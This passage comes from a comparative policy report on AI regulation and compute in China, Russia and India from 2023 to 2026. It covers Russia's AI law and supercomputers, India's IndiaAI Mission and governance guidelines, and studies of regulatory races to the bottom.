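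Other causes are plausible. SBS (2026), a South Korean broadcaster, reported Bloomberg's view that the planned rules are meant to balance AI's benefits against the risks of loss of control and cyberattacks. SBS added that Beijing also seems worried about social upheaval. The CAC has its own interest too, because its annual framework helps it keep its influence over AI policy, as Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* argued about the 2025 version.

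### Rivalry, growth and control

Economic growth is the best single explanation for the 2023 softening and an important one for the computing network. China wants the six networks to raise domestic demand and steady the economy, according to Xinhua, and it expects to spend more on underground pipes (about 5 trillion yuan) than on computing, which suggests that the AI race is not its only motive. Growth explains the 2026 tightening less well, but it may still be a factor. Companies may adopt agents faster if they trust them, and the sandboxes and transition periods suggest that officials still worry about the economic cost of rules.

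The party's wish for control explains why the CAC kept the duty to uphold "core socialist values" in 2023 even as it dropped stricter duties on data. Thorbecke argues that Beijing has little reason to let autonomous machines operate unchecked if they could weaken the party's control. This motive also fits the 2026 rules on agents, but it can't explain why the CAC gave up so much of its 2023 draft.

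Rivalry with the United States is the hardest factor to judge because it can encourage either leniency or caution. It helped justify the computing network. The Straits Times' *Six Networks* reports that competition over AI made infrastructure a strategic priority. The rivalry probably encouraged leniency in model rules in 2023 and caution in 2026. In *Trivium China Weekly Recap*, Schaefer interprets the tighter rules and the willingness to slow model releases as part of a decade-long contest over whose AI developing countries use and who sets the global rules. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* similarly describes Chinese developers as competing along other lines of progress. A country with those aims loses less from a month of safety tests than one that thinks the first to build a superhuman AI will win everything.

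Thorbecke thinks Chinese safety research undermines the American argument that competition with China prevents the United States from slowing down. This is partly right, because American officials can no longer assume that China will reject every precaution. But China's proposed law has no published text, and Chinese developers only recently began to release serious safety tests, so officials could still reasonably doubt how much those precautions will slow China down.

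## Russia: sovereign computing and the law on AI

Russia's government wants AI that no foreign power can switch off, but it builds its AI supercomputers with foreign chips. In March 2026 it published a strict draft law on AI. By July it had dropped most of the proposed duties on developers but kept a political check on the models it plans to support and use.

### One exaflop by 2030

In November 2023 President Vladimir Putin said that Russia had to increase the capacity of its supercomputers at least tenfold, calling this critical for generative AI, TASS reported. In the same speech he attacked Western dominance of the technology, according to GZERO Media. Russia's updated AI strategy of February 2024 set a target of 1 exaflop of combined capacity by 2030, up from 0.073 exaflops in 2022.

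The strategy doesn't specify a numerical precision for its target, but it almost certainly counts double-precision operations, as the TOP500 list does. The scores of the seven Russian machines on that list in November 2022 add up to almost exactly 0.073 exaflops, the strategy's figure for that year.

An exaflop takes about 15,000 H100s running at peak speed at double precision, but only about 500 at 8 bits. Even 15,000 H100s would provide less than a fifth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, and China's LineShine alone has more than twice the capacity that Russia wants from all its supercomputers.

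### MSU-270 and the chips inside it

Moscow State University's AI supercomputer, MSU-270, began operating in 2024. The university advertised 400 petaflops for AI work, presumably at low precision, so the figure isn't comparable with the national target, though it is nominally 40% of it. At 8-bit precision, about 200 H100s would provide 400 petaflops.

The chips came from Nvidia through a Chinese company, according to *"Sovereign" AI on Chinese Chips*, an investigation by T-invariant, an outlet that covers Russian science. The tender documents listed every component under a made-up brand, Solar Peak, but the specifications matched Nvidia products. Few people can use the machine, which belongs to an AI institute headed by Katerina Tikhonova, Putin's daughter. The outlet's sources say that most of the university's scientists have to use an older supercomputer that often fails.

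Western governments have banned sales of such chips to Russia since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. The Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell 'sovereign AI' abroad. Here's what it's really selling* reports that Russia's recorded imports of graphics processors and other AI chips in 2024 were 84% below their pre-war level, although this figure leaves out some shipments through third countries. Smuggling fills part of the gap. In December 2025 the Russian manufacturer Delta Computers unveiled what it called the country's most powerful AI platform, which can hold up to 20 of Nvidia's H200 chips. The company's founder admitted that "for now, we are on foreign chips", according to Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI*.

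Russian factories can't replace these imports soon. The country hopes to master 28-nanometre production, a technology that dates from 2011, by 2030, while the leading AI chips use 3-nanometre processes. Russian buyers are turning to China. The state bank VTB began installing Chinese GPUs in March 2026, and Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI development, said in May that it was looking for Chinese chips to run its GigaChat model. An engineer told T-invariant that running finished models on Chinese chips is feasible but creating new models is much harder.

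### How much compute, and how far behind

Nobody has published a reliable total for Russia's AI compute. The four largest Russian machines on the 2022 list, three owned by the internet company Yandex and one by Sberbank, had more than 4,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips. By Epoch AI's conversion method, that is equivalent to roughly 1,300 H100s, a reasonable minimum for Russia's total. Even if smuggling and Chinese chips have since raised the total thirtyfold, to about 40,000 H100s, Russia would have less than 1% of the compute that the Institute for Progress attributes to China.

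A government rule of December 2025 also suggests that Russian AI computing is small in scale. To get its AI hardware systems into a register that brings tax relief, a supplier must be able to run machine learning on at least 1,000 GPUs and have a 10-megawatt data centre in Russia. American companies would easily meet thresholds of this size, but a legal adviser quoted in Kommersant's *Интеллекту задали планку* (2025) said the rule would probably leave Russia with two or three dominant firms.

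Russia is three to five years behind the United States and China in generative AI, according to a Russian assessment that Sokolov, a Ukrainian analyst, found on the website of a government-backed centre at Moscow's Higher School of Economics. The centre's staff had good reason to understate the gap. The estimate covers what Russian developers can create themselves. Users are less far behind, because Russian companies can download and adapt recent Chinese open-weight models.

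More chips might not close the gap. Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames weak property rights and the lack of independent courts, which discourage people from building companies in Russia. He points to Nebius, a Netherlands-based company set up by a founder of Yandex, which sells AI computing to Microsoft under a contract that no firm in Russia could have won.

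### What Putin has asked for

Putin has used the race argument against regulation for years. In 2023 he said that if Russia banned something, it would develop elsewhere "and we will only fall behind", as quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Putin to Boost AI Work in Russia to Fight 'Dangerous' Western Monopoly*.

On November 19, 2025, he told officials to remove administrative and legal barriers to Russian AI as soon as possible. According to Nuclear Engineering International, he said that some countries had slowed their own progress by regulating and that Russia should not repeat their mistakes. TASS's *Russia must use its own technology for state, security functions* reports that he also ruled out foreign technology for government, security and law enforcement.

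In February 2026 Putin created a presidential commission on AI, whose members include the defence minister, the head of the FSB security service and the head of Sberbank. It coordinates AI adoption across the state and must also analyse the technology's risks (Afisha Daily, *Путин подписал указ о создании комиссии по вопросам развития ИИ*, 2026). At a meeting on April 10 he said that Russia's sovereignty, and even its existence, depended on keeping up with global change. He also said that regulation should stimulate AI and not hold it back, and that Russia would risk falling behind if it put up barriers to the open data and international cooperation that developers rely on (Moskva 24, *Владимир Путин собрал совещание по вопросам развития ИИ*, 2026).

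On November 26, 2026, Putin proposed a revised AI strategy running to 2036 and a national action plan. He also asked the government to simplify legislation to make it profitable for companies to invest in Russian AI, according to Regnum's *Наш ценностный код* (2026). But he also said the state should list the actions that an AI agent may not take without a human, according to Vedomosti's *Что заявил Путин о стратегии развития ИИ, суверенных моделях и запретах* (2026). He mentioned a "black October" of cyberattacks that used AI.

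Putin said Russia should also set its own requirements for the "safety, quality and behavior" of its models, according to Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026). His main argument was that a model trained on foreign values passes them on to millions of users without their noticing. He did not mention tests for dangerous capabilities in this context.

The speech was also less ambitious than some of his earlier ones. In 2017 Putin said that the leader in AI would rule the world. This time he said that owning the latest AI did not guarantee superiority, according to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, and he doubted that the giant computing centres being built for the most advanced models would pay off. His caution is consistent with how a distant laggard behaves in the model of Stafford and colleagues.

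### Experimental regimes

Russia has let companies test AI outside the ordinary rules since 2021, under a law on "experimental legal regimes" passed in July 2020. A company or agency proposes a trial, and the government approves a programme that specifies which legal requirements it suspends, for whom, where and for how long. The usual limit is three years. If the trial goes well, the government can change the rule for everyone. In one such trial, driverless lorries have carried freight on the motorway between Moscow and St Petersburg since 2023, with an engineer on board.

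These regimes loosen duties on users of AI, such as transport companies and hospitals, and do little for a developer training a large model. The law is also more than two years older than ChatGPT, so the current race in generative AI can't have prompted it. In 2024, legislators added a requirement that participants insure against harm caused by their AI and provided for commissions to investigate accidents.

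### From 21 articles to 13

The Ministry of Digital Development published its draft AI law on March 18, 2026, four months after Putin had asked for fewer barriers. The ministry said the rules would protect citizens from covert manipulation and discriminatory algorithms, Osborn reported for Reuters. T-invariant's *Punished for a Prompt* found that the draft was mainly about controlling what users ask and what machines answer. One article would bar users from trying to get round a model's built-in restrictions.

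Public comment closed on April 15. In June the government circulated a new version with 13 articles instead of 21 and a new title that referred to "supporting" AI instead of regulating it, according to Meduza's *Russia revises AI regulation bill* (2026). The State Duma, the lower house of parliament, passed it on July 8. Putin then signed it, and the law appeared on the official portal on July 26, according to Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026).

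| Subject | Draft of March 2026 | Law of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general | General-purpose models with at least 1 billion parameters |
| Testing | Operators must test systems for uses that could break Russian law | No general duty |
| Liability for unlawful output | Developers, operators and service owners, if they knew or should have known it was possible | Left to later rules |
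| "Trusted" models for critical infrastructure | Security agencies check them | Category dropped |
| Labels on AI content | Compulsory | Optional, but large platforms must let users add them |
| Training data for models with special status | Russian | Foreign data allowed |
| Foreign models | Government may ban or restrict them | No ban, but government may reserve some uses for Russian models |

Summaries by several law firms, including Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), confirm that the Act did not create the "trusted" category. Some accounts still describe the dropped provisions as law. *The Kremlin*, a profile of the Russian industry by the Indian think tank Gateway House, says the Act created the category.

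### Whom the law binds

The law creates two special statuses for AI models. A "sovereign" model must be developed entirely by a Russian-controlled company that can reproduce the whole process. A "national" model can include foreign components if they have an open-source licence, so a Russian company could build one on China's Qwen or DeepSeek. Both kinds must process requests and store data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia.

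Only developers of models with one of these statuses have specific safety duties, according to Pepeliaev Group's *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026). From March 1, 2027, they must keep the model secure, set rules for operating it, and keep enough technical documentation for others to assess its safety. The law doesn't list the security measures, so later rules will determine whether a developer must check, for instance, how well its model can carry out cyberattacks. A start-up that adapts Qwen for online shops and doesn't want either status has none of these duties.

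In return, developers of sovereign and national models can get state support and government data. They can also train on copyrighted works without infringing copyright, if they obtained a copy lawfully or the work is openly available. This copyright exception loosens a legal duty but not a safety rule.

In late November the ministry published draft rules on how a model gets its status. According to CNews' *Минцифры предложило правила для развития ИИ в России* (2026), there would be four steps:

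1. An institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences checks that the model complies with Russian law and fits the "cultural context".
2. The ministry checks the application and sends it to the security agencies for approval.
3. A government commission makes the decision.
4. The ministry adds the model to a public register.

These rules were still open for public comment at the end of November. Few companies are likely to apply. In *Модель поведения* (2026), one specialist told Kommersant that the planned criteria for national models would rule out about 90% of Russian firms that make AI products.

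### Values and foreign models

The July law still requires any sovereign or national model to comply with "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". It doesn't list forbidden answers, but other Russian laws already restrict what people can say about the war in Ukraine and many other subjects. The Atlantic Council expects developers to make their models refuse more than the law requires. A deputy minister at the ministry that drafted the law said in April that AI should have censorship of both questions and answers.

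Small Wars Journal (2026) traces this control to the mass protests in Moscow in December 2011, after which the Kremlin began to treat its citizens' values as a matter of national security. The control has little to do with an AI race. Checking values slows developers down, so a government that cared only about catching up would have dropped the check along with the rest.

The law does not ban foreign models. American services such as ChatGPT already block connections from Russia, and people reach them through VPNs. But the law lets the government decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. Officials say this is meant mainly for state information systems, but *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) warns that the list of restricted uses could grow. Systems running by March 1, 2027 have until September 2032 to switch, if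 their data is kept in Russia.

A separate bill would classify AI development and use as a strategic activity, and many foreign investors would then need government approval. Putin also wants smartphones sold in Russia to show a "choice window" that offers Russian AI apps next to foreign ones.

### Data centres in coal pits

Putin told his AI commission in November 2026 to work out public-private partnerships that could build data centres quickly and connect them directly to existing power stations. He had already asked for a programme, due by the end of December, for data centres in coal regions, mainly the Kuzbass and Yakutia. The governor of Kemerovo, the region that includes the Kuzbass, suggested putting them in disused pits about 300 metres deep, according to CNews' *Путин предложил создавать государственно-частные партнерства для ускоренного строительства ЦОД* (2026). Officials are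 also discussing 30 to 40 data centres that would each serve several regions.

So far these are plans, and none specifies a siting rule that the government would remove. Putin named shortages of electricity, power lines and components as the obstacles. The July law left data centre regulation to later rules, according to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026).

Wartime drone strikes damaged several Russian data centres in October 2026. The same month, the ministry recommended reinforced buildings and backup copies of data, preferably with the most important centres underground. The recommendations are not legally binding, but a company that follows them will build more slowly and at greater cost.

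### Why the draft became softer

Russian companies opposed the March draft, telling the government that it would raise their costs, delay products and drive development abroad. They also pointed out that no Russian model met the proposed definition of sovereignty, because all of them used foreign components and open datasets. According to T-invariant's *Chronicle of the Persecution of Scientists No. 32*, the Chinese model Qwen costs a small fraction of what Western equivalents cost to run, and companies fought the limits on data to preserve that low cost. A presidential council on civil law separately objected that parts of the draft contradicted the Civil Code.

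The government dropped the requirement for Russian data after Putin warned against barriers to open data, five days before public comment closed. Objections from companies probably explain most of the change, though Putin's fear of falling behind may have made it easier for officials to give way. He had made much the same argument in 2023 and 2025, and the ministry had still published a strict draft. In the spring of 2026, there was for the first time a specific text, and the companies that would have to obey it made specific complaints.

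Russia had no general AI law before 2026, so the July law added duties, as China's measures did in 2023. Putin's government declined to adopt stricter duties from the draft. Some of these, such as the testing duty and the liability rules, could have made AI safer, though they were aimed at unlawful content at least as much as at dangerous capabilities.

### Which rivals anyone names

Putin rarely names a rival country when he talks about AI. He has criticised the West's "monopoly", and he refers to "leading countries" that compete to own their models (TASS, *Generative AI technologies becoming subject of competition among leading countries*), to countries that spend far more than Russia, and to foreign defence ministries that invest in AI. China supplies many of Russia's chips and open-weight models, which gives him an obvious reason not to name it. He did not cite a particular foreign supercomputer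 in any of these speeches as a reason to change a rule. In November 2026 he described giant computing centres as a risk for the banks that finance them.

He said Russia must not again find itself in a position where someone presses a button and everything stops working, and recalled how Western companies left after the invasion. This fear of being cut off is a reason to demand Russian data centres and Russian control, but not to test models less.

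Other governments have had little cause to react to Russian supercomputers. A machine kept largely secret, with the computing power of a few hundred H100s, would be a weak reason to change a law in Washington, Beijing or Delhi. None of the American or Chinese rule changes between 2023 and 2026 described above was justified by one, and the United States cut off Russia's chip supply because of the invasion. Gateway House presents Russia to Indian readers as an example of how to build AI under sanctions, not as a competitor that India must match.

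Sokolov describes Russian reconnaissance drones that navigate without GPS using a small Nvidia module, and cites a Russian defence source who said that all new models at the front can lock on to a target and reach it without an operator. Russia can build these weapons without a large supercomputer, so its limited computing power is a poor measure of the military threat it poses.

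## India: public GPUs and the choice of voluntary guidelines

India's government subsidises computing time on a pool of more than 45,000 GPUs, most of which private companies own. It also plans an 8-exaflop AI supercomputer with partners from Abu Dhabi and California. In March 2024 the government told online platforms to get permission before releasing untested AI models, then dropped the demand two weeks later. It kept relying mainly on existing laws and voluntary measures until October 2026, when the IT minister said that India now needed a law to address the risks of AI.

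### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The Cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years, or about $1.25 billion (a crore is ten million). Computing gets the largest share, ₹4,563 crore, and developing Indian models gets ₹1,971 crore, according to Financial Express' *Inside India's Rs 10,372 crore AI push to reduce Silicon Valley reliance* (2026).

Companies such as Jio Platforms and Tata Communications bid to supply the GPUs, and start-ups, researchers and public bodies apply for time on them. In the first round, the government accepted ten suppliers with 18,693 GPUs, including 12,896 Nvidia H100s. Later suppliers have had to match an average price of nearly ₹115 ($1.30) per GPU-hour, according to Aryan's *Govt to release draft AI regulation paper within 30 days*. At that price, using eight GPUs for 1,000 hours costs about ₹920,000 ($10,500)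 before any subsidy.

The mission originally aimed for 10,000 GPUs. Its pool passed 38,000 in 2025 and 45,000 by June 2026, and the official target is now 100,000, according to the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026).

By March 2026 the mission had approved 190 projects, according to TelecomTalk's *Over 38,000 GPUs Onboarded on AI Compute Portal Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). Government bodies ran 78 of them, start-ups and small businesses 76, and researchers and students 36. By August the number had risen to 237, with a total of 9.3 million GPU-hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026).

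That is a small part of the pool's capacity. If all 45,000 GPUs ran continuously, they would deliver 9.3 million GPU-hours in about nine days. At ₹115 an hour, those hours would cost roughly ₹107 crore, about 2% of the mission's computing budget. The government lists its 20 foundation-model projects separately, so they may add much more use. Suppliers still seem worried about demand. In October the IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, offered to guarantee the use of new GPUs for up to five years.

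Vaishnaw promised in January 2026 to launch a better-funded "AI Mission 2.0" within five or six months, but the government had apparently not approved it by early December. Vaishnaw also said investment in the first phase was $70 billion, according to The New Indian Express' *Govt preparing to launch AI Mission 2.0 after $70 bn investment*. That is more than 50 times the mission's budget, so he was presumably counting private data centres.

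### Which machines are running

| System | Capacity | Status by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared GPUs of the IndiaAI Mission | More than 45,000 GPUs from 15 suppliers | Available to users |
| National Supercomputing Mission | 40 machines, 68 petaflops in total | Running |
| Government system in Delhi | About 1.1 exaflops, precision not stated | Ordered by August |
| Condor Galaxy India | 8 exaflops at 16 bits | Contract signed in May, no opening date announced |

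The 40 scientific machines belong to a programme that India launched in 2015. The Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) in Pune and the Indian Institute of Science in Bengaluru run it, according to IANS's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026). C-DAC's best-known AI machines, AIRAWAT and PARAM Siddhi-AI, are in Pune, and its Bengaluru centre has a smaller one, PARAM Utkarsh. If the total of 68 petaflops was measured in double precision, as is usual for such machines, it is about 3% of LineShine's score and close to what Russia had in 2022.

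The Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras presented Condor Galaxy India, an 8-exaflop supercomputer, at the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Their partners are C-DAC and an Abu Dhabi university. The system will be located in India, operate under Indian rules and keep all its data in the country, according to the Abu Dhabi Media Office (2026).

Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 to build supercomputer for India* (2026) described the machine's 8 exaflops as competitive with the world's leading supercomputers. The comparison is misleading because the figure counts 16-bit operations, not the 64-bit ones used to rank scientific machines, as Elektroniktidningen's *Indien får amerikansk AI-superdator av Abu Dhabi* pointed out. ServerNews' *G42 из ОАЭ и Cerebras построят в Индии национальный ИИ-суперкомпьютер* calculated that 64 of Cerebras's largest chips, at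 125 petaflops each, would provide exactly 8 exaflops. The contract, which the partners signed during Prime Minister Narendra Modi's visit to Abu Dhabi, specifies 64 Cerebras systems, according to Verdict's *G42 finalises deal with India for Condor Galaxy AI supercomputer*.

### Whether India could train a frontier model

At 16-bit precision, Condor Galaxy India will match about 8,000 H100s, a tenth of the capacity of Huawei's data centre at Horinger. At 40% of its peak speed, a good rate for a large training run, it would need about a year to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law on frontier models. It could repeat the training of the model underlying DeepSeek's R1 in about 12 days. It would therefore suit training a capable mid-sized model, but not a frontier model.

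The shared GPUs could reach 10²⁶ operations in about two months at the same efficiency if they were all H100s in one cluster. But they are a mix of chips from 15 companies and do not form one cluster.

The models the mission has paid for are much smaller. Socket AI, a Bengaluru company, released EKA-1 in November 2026. The model has 26 billion parameters and was trained on 7.5 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, its training took at most 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, about 1.2% of California's threshold.

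India's biggest training clusters are private and partly foreign. The American cloud company Vultr has launched one in Chennai that should hold about 10,000 of AMD's MI355X chips, according to The New Indian Express' *Vultr launches 20-MW AI supercluster in Chennai*. At AMD's stated peak speed, the cluster would have about three times the capacity of Condor Galaxy India. The Indian conglomerate L&T plans a cluster of more than 10,000 Nvidia B300s in the same city for January 2027, but has promised much of it to an American customer, according to Voice&Data's *L&T expands Chennai AI data centre with Nvidia B300 GPUs*.

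### The permission rule of March 2024

On March 1, 2024, seven weeks before a general election began, the IT ministry (MeitY) sent platforms an advisory on AI. It told them to get the government's "explicit permission" before offering Indian users any "under-tested" or unreliable model. It also told them to prevent bias and report to the ministry on their compliance.

The ministry was concerned about political content. The advisory mentioned threats to the integrity of elections, according to Swarajya (2024). A week earlier, a junior IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, had accused Google of breaking Indian law after its Gemini chatbot answered a question about whether Modi was a fascist.

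The advisory left important terms undefined. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* reports that experts didn't know what "untested" or "Indian Internet" meant and feared the rule would stifle start-ups. A small company with a new Hindi chatbot, for example, couldn't tell whether it needed permission or how long an answer would take.

Founders and investors objected within days. Aravind Srinivas, head of the American AI company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", according to IPRMENTLAW (2024). Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz also attacked it, according to Kowatek's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*. Chandrasekhar then said the ministry had meant large platforms and not start-ups, though the advisory had made no such exception.

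On March 15 the ministry replaced the advisory with a version that dropped the permission and reporting requirements and asked platforms to label unreliable models to warn users that the answers might be wrong. AZB & Partners' *MeitY Revises AI Advisory, Does Away with Government Permission Requirement* (2024) presumed that industry's concerns prompted the change. Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, took the reversal as a sign of agility, though it could equally suggest that officials had not consulted the companies first.

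The best-known objections were about the burden on companies, especially start-ups, rather than about a rival state. Srinivas may have meant that India would lose business to other countries, but that is a general argument about competitiveness. The government also had its own reason not to make AI start-ups wait for permission, because it was about to subsidise them through the IndiaAI Mission, which the Cabinet approved on March 7, between the two advisories.

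India clearly loosened its rules in this episode, but the effect on safety is less clear. The rule would have let officials veto chatbots shortly before an election, but it did not define a test that a model had to pass, so officials might have delayed a dangerous model or one that was only offensive.

### The guidelines of November 2025

The ministry published a draft on AI governance in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 comments. A committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a computer scientist at IIT Madras, then revised it heavily. The final version, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), came out on November 5 and concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "given the current assessment of risks", because existing laws already cover many harms. For example, the criminal code and the Information Technology Act apply to someone who impersonates another person with a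 deepfake, and the data protection law applies to a developer who trains a model on personal data without consent.

For emerging risks, the committee preferred voluntary measures because it thought that binding rules could burden a young industry, that voluntary measures can change faster, and that experience with them can show which ones to make compulsory. Since regulators have limited capacity and no single agency is responsible for new technologies, it also proposed an AI Governance Group to coordinate policy across ministries and regulators.

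The committee admitted that existing law has gaps. India bans testing to determine a foetus's sex, because some parents abort girls, but AI that reads medical scans could reveal it in ways the law's drafters did not foresee. The committee wanted a review of such laws and targeted amendments.

This approach is weakest on the dangers of frontier models. The criminal code can punish someone who attacks a power grid with an AI model, but it doesn't require the developer to test beforehand whether the model can help with such an attack. The guidelines do discuss loss of control, and recommend human approval at critical points and automatic cut-offs for systems that act too fast for people to intervene, such as trading software. They also propose a national database of AI incidents, to which companies could report without fear of penalties. None of this is binding, and the guidelines recommend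 that regulators avoid compulsory approvals and licences "unless deemed necessary", which would rule out most versions of the March 2024 demand.

The government set up the AI Safety Institute under the IndiaAI Mission to test AI systems, draft standards, advise regulators and represent India in the international network of such institutes. It cannot punish a company or block a model, because enforcement stays with existing regulators such as the central bank. The institute may still have little capacity of its own. In November 2026 officials told NDTV that they were "considering" an AI safety institute, even though the government had already set one up.

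The committee often mentions "global competitiveness", usually in a list with economic growth and inclusion. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", which favours responsible innovation over caution when all else is equal. But the committee doesn't argue that a particular country will overtake India if India regulates. It mentions the United States and China mainly in a passage on diplomacy and a table of foreign rules. The foreword does criticise the control of most computing power, data and models by a few global players, and it proposes wider access as the remedy.

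### Critics and defenders

DT Next's *A roadmap to balance AI progress with accountability* reports that experts welcomed the guidelines as friendly to innovation but criticised their unclear enforcement and lack of independent oversight. Ravindran replied that the document was as much about helping the country adopt AI as about avoiding its risks.

The government sometimes described the guidelines as stricter than they are. In December 2025 a junior minister told Parliament that they "do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI systems". The same statement, Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines do not allow unrestricted deployment of high-risk AI* (2025), adds that the guidelines create no independent audits, appeals or new oversight bodies. A company that ignored them would face a penalty only if it also broke another law.

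The Supreme Court lawyer NS Nappinai says India needs "a robust AI law soon". In NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute*, she accepts the rules for online platforms as a stopgap but wants duties for anyone who uses AI and specific criminal offences to deter misuse.

The best defence of the existing approach is that the same technology carries different risks in different sectors. NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law* argues that an error in a hospital can threaten a life, while an error in a credit check costs money, so each sector's regulator should set its own standards. This argument works well for hospitals and banks, but less well for a general-purpose model that can write malware for any user, because no single sector's regulator is responsible for it.

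### From voluntary measures to a promised law

When the ministry launched the guidelines, its top official, S. Krishnan, said that legislation might come later, depending on "the emerging risks and capabilities", according to Analytics Insight's *India Adopts Hands-Off AI Governance to Boost Innovation*. Within months, in 2026, the government adopted rules that gave platforms less time to remove harmful AI-generated content.

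By July 2026 Krishnan was arguing for wider rules. In an interview published by Prokerala as *India working on balanced AI regulatory framework with safeguards, innovation in focus* (2026), he said that the United States had been the loudest opponent of AI regulation but was now regulating access to some frontier models, which showed that thinking had changed. He may have overstated the American restrictions, since Trump's June review order was voluntary. But he took caution in a leading AI country as a reason for India to regulate too, which is the reverse of the race argument.

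On October 8 Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month. Krishnan said the existential risks of AI had become much more explicit in recent months, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*. Two weeks later Vaishnaw went further, saying the risks had "crossed a threshold" and required a law. He wanted people to keep control of AI agents and be able to stop them, and said safety had to moderate the race to innovate, according to Hindustan Times' *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*.

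Officials have given different accounts of what the law would contain. In mid-November, unnamed sources said the government was considering separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, possibly including tests before launch, and might introduce a bill in the parliamentary session beginning in early 2027 (NDTV Profit's *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch*). A week later, other officials told NDTV they wanted to use existing laws where possible and avoid a separate regime for AI. Vaishnaw expects industry to do most of the work.

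The paper was still unpublished in early December. Hindustan Times' *MeitY cites developments in advanced AI models as consultation paper delayed* cites an official as saying that the delay arose because the ministry kept having to add new developments, most recently AI discoveries that affect encryption. The paper will set out general principles and leave detailed rules to each sector's regulator. India has changed its declared policy but has not yet changed its law on frontier models.

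### Whether a rival moved the rules

| | Advisory of March 2024 | Guidelines of November 2025 | Law promised in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What India had built | Scientific machines, but no shared GPU pool | Pool of about 38,000 GPUs | Pool of over 45,000 GPUs, with Condor Galaxy India still to come |
| Which rule changed | Permission requirement dropped | None, since India declined to adopt an AI law | None yet, but ministers promised one |
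| What came just before | Protests by founders and investors | Public consultation, after Stargate and DeepSeek's R1 | AI incidents, LineShine's debut and new American oversight |
| Who named a rival | No minister | Nobody as a reason for lighter rules | Krishnan, as a reason to regulate |
| Best explanation | Burden on start-ups and a badly drafted rule | Growth, faith in existing laws and fear of burdening a young industry | More capable and less predictable models |

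Stargate and R1 may have made Indian officials more eager for a domestic AI industry in the months before the guidelines came out. But the ministry had told Parliament in 2023, before either, that it was not considering a law to regulate the growth of AI. It held much the same position for over two years, while foreign governments and companies kept announcing large clusters.

The promised law is better evidence of what influences Indian policy. In 2026 India was expanding its own computing and China's LineShine ranked first in the world, yet Indian ministers moved towards stricter rules. They cited risks, loss of control and new AI capabilities, and none used LineShine or any other foreign supercomputer to argue for or against the law.

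### Racing or avoiding dependence

Vaishnaw often ranks India among the world's top three or four "AI ecosystems". A Stanford index published in 2025 put the country third, but it measures many kinds of activity, including research and start-ups. India has only a percent or two of the world's AI compute. The IndiaAI Mission's budget averages about $250 million a year, less than a thousandth of what leading American companies planned to spend on AI in 2026. That is too little for a serious attempt to overtake the United States or China.

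Indian officials talk more about dependence. In October Krishnan warned that foreign companies could learn from Indian data through their proprietary models, and said India wanted to preserve its "strategic autonomy", according to Financial Express' *Regulations, risks, and open source*. The government therefore favours open-weight models, which an Indian ministry or bank can run on its own computers without sending data abroad. Small models such as EKA-1 suit this purpose even though they are much less capable than the leading models.

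India is replacing some kinds of dependence with others. Condor Galaxy India will keep data in the country, but an Emirati company will supply it with American chips. The shared pool also runs on imported GPUs. Tata's planned factory in Gujarat will make chips at 28 nanometres or larger, which is too old a technology for leading AI processors. The roadmap for Indian-made GPUs covers only chips for running finished models. In February 2026 India joined Pax Silica, an American-led coalition on chip and AI supply chains. India is spreading its dependence among friendly suppliers, which is more realistic than trying to end it.

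This position gives India less reason to loosen rules on frontier models than the race argument suggests. If the government required tests only for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, EKA-1 would be far below the threshold. The requirement would apply mostly to the foreign companies whose models Indians already use. The main drawback for India would be that some of those companies might release their models there later, or not at all.

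## Studies of whether rivalry loosens rules, and whether looser rules help

Researchers have studied for decades, mostly in environmental law, whether governments loosen rules to keep up with competitors. Governments respond to one another, but environmental standards have risen far more often than fallen. There is much less research on AI, and it rarely measures changes in the law. There is little evidence that looser rules would give the United States a lasting lead over China.

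### Competition between American states

In a "race to the bottom", governments that compete for investment weaken their rules one after another, until all have weaker rules than they would have chosen together. For instance, a state might inspect factories less often because its neighbour has cut back on inspections.

Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, studied how American states enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste between 1985 and 2000. States do much of the enforcement themselves, so two states can enforce the same federal law very differently. He estimated whether a state's enforcement changed when enforcement changed in the states it competed with for investment.

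In a race to the bottom, a state that inspects more factories than its competitors should cut back when they do, but a state that inspects fewer should not respond when they inspect more, because it already has the advantage. Konisky found that states clearly reacted to their competitors but did not fit this pattern, because they also followed competitors when doing so probably made them less attractive to industry. He also surveyed senior state regulators for his doctoral thesis, *Regulatory competition and the politics of environmental enforcement*, and concluded that competition led some states to weaken enforcement and others to strengthen it.

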